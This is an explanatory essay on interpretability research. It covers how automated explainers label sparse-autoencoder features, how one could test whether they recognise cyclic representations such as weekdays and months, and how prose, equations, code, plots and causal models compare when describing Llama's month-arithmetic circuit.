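An explainer that writes and tests its own inputs doesn't have to rely on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), does this for SAE features in Gemma 2 models. For each proposed label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then measures the activations. It scores the label on seven measures and revises it based on where it did worst.

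These experiments can reveal something the first label missed. InterpAgent's starting label for one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels added informal French, the main thing that activated the feature.

To test the method more widely, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original label against versions from up to four rounds of revision. The table shows which ranked first.

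| Explainer | Features | Original label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These win rates compare one original label with as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's original labels came first more often than equal chance would predict. In GPT-4o mini's largest run, with 1,500 features, the original came first for 39.1% of features, while no single round of revision came first for more than 18.1%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret the win rates as a consistent improvement. The French example shows that experiments can improve a label, but the win rates don't show that they usually do.

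InterpAgent could in principle discover a feature's tuning curve by writing lines of many different lengths. But its standard procedure sorts prompts into those that should activate the feature and those that shouldn't. If the active prompts end about 62 characters into a line and the others end after 10, the labels "about 62 characters in" and "far into the line" both separate the two groups perfectly. The agent would also need to test a position such as 120 to find that the activation falls again.

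InterpAgent may also miss a repeating pattern, because it can report a feature as polysemantic (having several unrelated meanings) when two different labels do equally well. For example, it might give a feature that responds to years ending in 7 the separate labels "1987" and "1997", although one periodic rule covers both.

InterpAgent also explains features one at a time. Its search component can find many candidates by testing which features are more active on one group of prompts than on the others, but it passes them on individually. It also reduces each feature's activations to one number per prompt, such as their average over the last few tokens. Averaging over tokens at different positions would blur a feature that peaks at one point in a line.

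Other recent explainers also start from single features. *SAGE* (2025), another agent system, describes activations with the standard SAE equation, which gives each feature one number. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), the researchers show a model a blank white image, strengthen one feature in the part that processes images, and ask the model to describe what it sees, so they need no examples. They define a feature as a direction, so each description covers one direction. A similar method could move an activation around a circle and collect a description at each point, which would give an explainer evidence about the order of the values.

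### A test for order and cycles

None of these studies tests whether an explainer can recognize a cyclic representation. A direct test would have to show the explainer several features at once, because one feature is rarely enough to distinguish a cycle from a line.

Suppose an SAE has seven weekday features, each with an activation of 1 on its own day, 0.62 on the days before and after, and 0 on the rest. If the days were on a line from Monday to Sunday instead of a ring, only the Monday and Sunday features would change, because each would lose one neighbour. The other five would have the same activations, so no explainer could tell the ring from the line by looking at only one of them.

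A language model has learned from its training data that weeks repeat, so the names of the days would also reveal the answer. The test should replace each name with a randomly assigned letter. The next table shows where each feature has its weaker activations if the days form a ring, if they form a line, and in a control with no consistent order.

| Feature's strongest value | Weaker values, ring | Weaker values, line | Weaker values, shuffled control |
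|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, G | D, G | C, F |
| B | E, F | F | A, G |
| C | E, G | E, G | D, F |
| D | A, F | A, F | B, E |
| E | B, C | C | A, D |
| F | B, D | B, D | E, G |
| G | A, C | A, C | B, D |

In the ring column, the overlaps lead from A to D, F, B, E, C and G, and then back to A. In the line column, the same path breaks between B and E. In the control, each feature also has one strong and two weaker activations, so an explainer can't identify the ring just by counting activations. But some overlaps in the control go only one way. For example, the feature for A is weakly active at C, while the feature for C isn't active at A.

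Seven values have 6!/2 = 360 possible orders around a ring, if rotations and reflections count as the same. An explainer that guessed at random would therefore be right once in 360 attempts on average. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders.

A full version of the test could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect groups of features for quantities whose structure they know. Weekdays and months would provide cycles. Character counts would provide an order without a cycle, as would some of the quantities that Bassi and Tomar studied, such as indentation and table position. Artificial features with added noise would show how much disorder an explainer can tolerate.
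2. They present each group in several forms: the strongest passages for each feature, passages from its whole range of activations, a table of its average activation at each value, and a plot of the same averages.
3. They mix the real groups with shuffled ones and ask whether the values form a cycle, a line or neither, and in what order.
4. They withhold one feature from each group and ask the explainer to predict where it should be active, given its strongest value and some of its other activations.

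Comparing the forms would separate the two causes of failure. If an explainer finds the cycle in the table but not in the passages, the passages didn't make the evidence clear enough. If it fails with the table too, it was given the pattern and missed it. The shuffled groups would show how often it reports a cycle that isn't there, which is necessary because an explainer that always answers "cycle" would be right about every ring.

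Another control would keep the real names but rearrange the days in the same way for every feature, so that Monday's neighbours might be Thursday and Saturday. The activations would still form a ring, but not in calendar order. An explainer that uses the activations should report the new order. If it gives the calendar order, its answer comes from what it learned about weeks in training, and its correct answers on unaltered weekday features would be weak evidence that it can recognize a cycle.

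## What can prose, equations, code and plots each say about a geometric representation?

Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Researchers could record this as a label, a paragraph, an equation, a program, a plot or a diagram. Some of these formats leave out the sum. The formats also differ in how easily someone could discover that a description is wrong.

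### Six descriptions of one calculation

The shortest description is a label, such as "calendar month arithmetic". This label is correct, but it would also fit a model that rotates around a ring of twelve months.

An exact paragraph can rule that model out:

When asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B represents the starting month on a twelve-point ring at the month's token. By layer 18, it has copied the month and the offset to the last token. That layer's MLP adds them as ordinary numbers, counting January as 1, and writes the sum as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and possibly 20 and 50. Later layers convert the sum to a month but make many mistakes when the sum exceeds 12. The evidence covers offsets from 1 to 24.

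An equation can describe the last token's activation just after layer 18:

h ≈ m + Σ V_T (cos(2πs/T), sin(2πs/T)), with s = k + n

Here k is the number of the starting month, n is the offset, and the sum runs over the periods T. Each matrix V_T places one circle in activation space, and m is a fixed offset. The answer's month number is 1 + ((s − 1) mod 12), so s = 14 gives 2.

The same steps fit into a short Python program:

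```python
from math import cos, pi
MONTHS = ("January February March April May June July "
          "August September October November December").split()

def months_after(start, offset):
    k = MONTHS.index(start) + 1                # August is 8
    angles = {T: 2 * pi * (k + offset) / T for T in (2, 5, 10, 20, 50)}
    def match(s):                              # agreement on all circles
        return sum(cos(a - 2 * pi * s / T) for T, a in angles.items())
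    total = max(range(2, 37), key=match)       # 14
    return MONTHS[(total - 1) % 12]            # February
```

The part of the program that turns angles back into a month is guesswork, because Feucht and colleagues did not trace how Llama's later layers do this.

A plot can show how one neuron responds to every combination of month and offset. This one is for an idealized neuron:

```
offset      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
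January     .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
February    .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
March       #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .
April       .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .
May         .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
June        .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .
July        .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .
August      .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
September   .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
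October     .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
November    .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
December    .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
```

Its caption could read, "Each # marks a high activation. The marks form diagonals because the activation depends only on the sum, and the diagonals are ten steps apart because the neuron responds to sums of 4, 14 and 24." A neuron that responded to the answer "February" on a calendar ring would have diagonals twelve steps apart, at sums of 2, 14 and 26.

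Finally, a causal model names each quantity and where it sits in the network. This version is based on the diagram that Feucht and colleagues give in an appendix:

| Variable | Value here | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | August | Last token, before the layer 18 MLP, in 8 dimensions |
| Offset | 6 | Last token, before the layer 18 MLP, in 8 dimensions |
| Number of the starting month | 8 | None reported |
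| Length of the cycle | 12 | None reported |
| Sum | 14 | Last token, after the layer 18 MLP |
| Answer | February | Last token, on a ring by layers 22 to 25 |

The empty entries show that the diagram includes more than the evidence supports. The researchers searched only for the starting month, the offset and the answer, and inferred the sum from patching.

### How the formats compare

The next table rates the six descriptions on the same five questions. The ratings are judgements about this one example.

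| Format | Can someone run it? | Can a test prove it wrong? | Does it give the operation? | Does it give the range? | Can a non-specialist read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | No | Hardly | No | No | Yes |
| Exact prose | No | Yes, once someone turns it into predictions | Yes | Yes, if the writer includes it | Mostly |
| Equation | Yes, once m and V have values | Yes, by its error on new activations | It gives the sum, but not how the MLP forms it | Only with limits on k and n | No |
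| Code | Yes | Yes, but a test of its answers can miss a wrong method | Yes | Only if it checks its inputs | Partly |
| Plot | No | Yes, if its caption makes a prediction | Partly, through the direction of the stripes | Yes, on its axes | Yes, with a caption |
| Causal model | Yes, by swapping values in the diagram and the network | Yes, one variable at a time | Yes | Only through the questions tested | Partly |

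An equation can fit a shape even if the model doesn't use that shape in the calculation. A twelve-point ring, for example, fits the token for the starting month but not the sum at layer 18. An equation with enough terms can also fit any set of points exactly. For twelve points, a constant, five pairs of sine and cosine waves and one alternating wave are enough, so a good fit means little unless the equation has far fewer terms or predicts the points for months left out of the fit.

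Code has a similar weakness. This program rotates around the calendar ring:

```python
def months_after(start, offset):
    angle = 30 * (MONTHS.index(start) + 1 + offset) % 360
    return MONTHS[angle // 30 - 1]
```

The shorter program gives the same answer as the longer one to all 288 month questions, so comparing their answers can't show which is closer to Llama. Both programs are incomplete, because they are always right and Llama gets about 100 of the questions wrong. To choose between them, researchers have to look at an intermediate value in the calculation, as Feucht and colleagues did by patching month questions into sums.

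### A formal language for labels

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to make labels more exact without making them longer. They replaced prose with a small formal language based on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches related forms such as "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches words for colors, such as "blue". A description can limit these units to a context, put them in sequence, offer alternatives or make one optional.

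The phrase "six months after August" would match `[:field number:][:symbol months after:][:field month:]`. This pattern specifies the order of words in the text, but the language has no component for the order of the months, the distance between two months or the fact that January follows December. Listing the months as alternatives doesn't specify their order, since "January or February" matches the same text as "February or January". A pattern also either matches or doesn't, so it can't express that a feature is strongest on Monday and weaker on Tuesday.

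Boggust and colleagues developed the language by examining thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding components until it could describe them all. Each description covers a single feature, so they could easily have missed an order that appears only across several features.

The stricter format produces more consistent and shorter labels than prose. When an explainer described the same feature five times from different samples of text, the semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two standard prose methods. The median semantic regex had 41 characters, while the prose labels had medians of 55 and 139. The paper reports that semantic regexes are as accurate as prose, although in one comparison of 520 features, the longer prose labels had a fuzzing score of 0.89 and the semantic regexes 0.83.

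In a user study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of features and wrote phrases that should or shouldn't activate them. Semantic regexes did at least as well as prose for 9 of the 12 features. One exception was a feature for days of the week in full sentences. Its semantic regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label mentioned "specific events" and led people to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly. All the participants worked with language models, so the study doesn't show whether a non-specialist could read either format.

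### Programs extracted from networks

Researchers can also derive code from a network instead of writing it by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running set of numbers called a hidden state. For each of 62 tasks, they trained the smallest network they could find that solved it perfectly. They then simplified the weights and checked whether the hidden states h lay on a regular grid,

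h = A k + b

where k is a list of whole numbers, A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. If so, the method replaced each state with its whole numbers and searched for the simplest formula that updates them. It could also convert states to bits.

The method produced correct programs for 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 in total. One extracted program adds binary numbers by carrying, and the researchers used a formal verification tool to prove that it works for all binary numbers, a guarantee that a plot or a paragraph can't give.

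The results for cyclic tasks were worse. The method extracted a program for keeping a running total modulo 3, but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. This could be partly because the networks arranged their states in a ring. In a plane, the corners of an equilateral triangle, a square or a regular hexagon can lie on a regular grid, but those of a regular pentagon, heptagon or octagon can't. The method would therefore fail on a network that arranged seven remainders evenly around a ring. Rings of four and six points would fit, so this can't explain every failure. Michaud and colleagues list noise and continuous variables as the main causes of failure but don't show how these networks arranged their states.

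The extracted code also depends on the choice of coordinates. Without its simplification steps, the method produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483 for the task of adding the last five numbers. With those steps, it produced a program that stores five numbers, shifts them along and adds them. The simplifications change the coordinates of the hidden state but not the network's outputs, much as rotating the axes of the weekday circle changes its coordinates but not the circle. The readable program is easier to learn from, but the network's original numbers are not evidence for it over the other program.

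Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used code to describe attention heads in language models. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to read summaries of what a head attends to and write a Python function that predicts the same pattern from the text alone. They scored each function from 0 to 1 by how much its predicted attention overlapped with the actual attention. The best available function for each head scored 0.69 on average for GPT-2 and 0.79 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

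For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best function was one that Claude had written for a different head. Some functions are evidently general enough to fit many heads, so a good match is weak evidence that a function captures how a particular head works. The functions also can't contain any of the model's geometry, because they read only text. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses certain heads to detect the end of a line. A function could imitate one of these heads by counting characters with Python's `len` and subtracting, and it might predict the attention well without using a curve.

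Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the functions. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Functions from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time 5 to 10% of heads were replaced. But in TinyLlama, deleting the best-matched heads, up to about a quarter of all heads, did no more harm than replacing them. A function can therefore pass this test only because the head it replaces does very little.

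### Plotting a neuron against both numbers

A plot over two inputs can show a rule that a label or a simpler plot would hide. Feucht and colleagues made such plots for the 28 neurons that Llama uses to add, with a row for each starting value and a column for each offset. Horizontal stripes mean that only the starting value matters, vertical stripes mean that only the offset matters, and diagonal stripes mean that only the sum matters.

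When activations are averaged over all questions with the same sum, the two neurons with period 2 seem to respond to odd and even sums. The plots show that the "even" neuron responds when both numbers are even but not when both are odd, although the sum is even in either case. The label "active when the sum is even" would therefore fit the averages but be wrong for half of the questions with even sums.

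Such plots work because there are only two inputs, each with a short range of values. They can't show a third input, and they show only what a neuron responds to, not what later layers do with its output.

### Waves and arches from smoothness alone

PCA plots can show waves and arches even when the data contain neither. This happens, for example, when a model represents n values in order, and each step from one value to the next has length 1 and is perpendicular to all earlier steps. The squared distance between values i and j is then |i − j|, so the path has no period and never curves back toward its start.

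PCA finds the eigenvectors of the table of dot products between these points, measured from their average. For this path, they are the same as the eigenvectors of a simpler operation, which compares each value with its two neighbours:

2vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁ = μvᵢ

At each end, the missing neighbour counts as equal to the end value. Cosines solve this equation, so the k-th principal component is

vᵢ = cos(πk(i − ½)/n), with μ = 4 sin²(πk/2n)

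The variance of each component is proportional to 1/μ, so the slowest waves come first. The first component is half a wave, which falls steadily from one end of the path to the other, and the second is a full wave. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the second component against the first is always an arch-shaped parabola.

For 150 values, the first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the first six for 91%. By comparison, six components captured 95% for the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the curve's low number of components and wavy appearance are weak evidence for a special shape. The interventions on the curve and the attention heads that slide it along itself are better evidence.

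On the artificial path, every step also turns in the same direction around the centre of the plot, and the second component completes one cycle every 150 characters. The character counts that T-Tech plotted for Llama 3.1 8B follow almost the same pattern.

If the months lay on an open path, January and December would be at opposite ends of an arch. In a real plot they are next to each other, which smoothness alone doesn't explain. But if a path of twelve otherwise random steps has to return to its starting point, its first two principal components form an exact circle, with 63% of the variance. A ring in a PCA plot is therefore good evidence that neighbouring months are similar, including December and January.

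Shuffling the order of the values is a poor control for this artefact. It removes the smoothness along with any real shape, so the unshuffled data will look better whether or not the shape is real. A fairer test would compare the plot with plots of random smooth paths that have the same step lengths.

### Testing named shapes against each other

Instead of judging a plot by eye, researchers can name several shapes in advance and measure which fits best. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* turns each shape into a rule for how far apart two values should be. If δ is the gap between two dates as a fraction of a year, four of its seven rules give these distances:

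| Shape | Rule | January and February | January and July | January and December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Half circle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 0.26 | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 0.52 | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| Separate clusters | 1 for any two different values | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other three are logarithmic versions of the line and half circle, and a circle with discrete steps. For each rule, the method learns a matrix W that projects activations into three dimensions, so that their distances match the rule as closely as possible. It then calculates the stress on examples it didn't use for fitting,

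S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

where dᵢⱼ is the distance that the rule predicts. Lower is better.

The researchers used prompts about three people and three dates. When the prompt ended by asking who did something first, a circle best fitted the representation at the last token in almost all the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested. When the same sentences ended with a question about who was born in spring, separate clusters fitted best. The shape depends on the question as well as the concept, so a description of "the month representation" has to specify the token and task. The circle's purpose in the first task is unclear, since finding the earliest date within one year needs only a line. The circle may simply have carried over from the date tokens.

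Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions found by the method reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the information in those dimensions matters, but it doesn't show what shape the representation has, because any shape would give the same result.

The method can compare only the shapes that researchers supply, and the scores are often close. For the locations of cities in Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29 on a logarithmic scale and the next-best shape scored 2.12. The researchers repeated the comparison 500 times on resampled data to establish a clear winner for each task, but this can only make them more certain of a small difference. They suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once.

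Smoothness is a simpler possible explanation. On the artificial path with perpendicular steps, a projection can place the values on a line, a half circle or a closed circle. It will also place a value left out of the fit close to the right position, because that value lies between its neighbours. Several smooth shapes would therefore fit well even though the path has none of them. The paper's control with randomized labels wouldn't detect this, for the same reason that shuffling fails for PCA plots.

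### Can't prose express any equation?

One could object that this comparison is unfair to prose, since an equation abbreviates a sentence. Everything in the geometry of these representations can be described in English, and the exact paragraph about August includes the sum, the periods and the range.

This is true of language in general, but explainers' labels use only a small part of what language can express. The exact paragraph is over 500 characters long, several times the median for either prose method in the study of semantic regexes. In their original prompt, which Boggust and colleagues reproduce, Bills and colleagues ask for a single sentence about what a neuron responds to. That suits a feature for the word "Advertisement", but they don't ask for a coordinate, an operation or a range.

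Longer labels aren't necessarily more exact. One feature in the user study responded to the phrase "expected to". Its prose label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. This misled a participant into thinking the feature wouldn't activate on a sentence that merely quoted the phrase, but it activated strongly. The shorter label `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` avoided the problem.

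Prose also makes small errors easy to overlook. One example is the rule "Divide the sum by twelve, and the remainder is the number of the month." The causal model that Feucht and colleagues published uses the same rule, with January as 1 and December as 12. The rule correctly gives February as six months after August, since 8 + 6 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. But for six months after June, the sum is 12 and the remainder is 0, and there is no month 0. Most readers would supply December without noticing the mistake, whereas a program that looked up month 0 in a table numbered from 1 to 12 would stop with an error.
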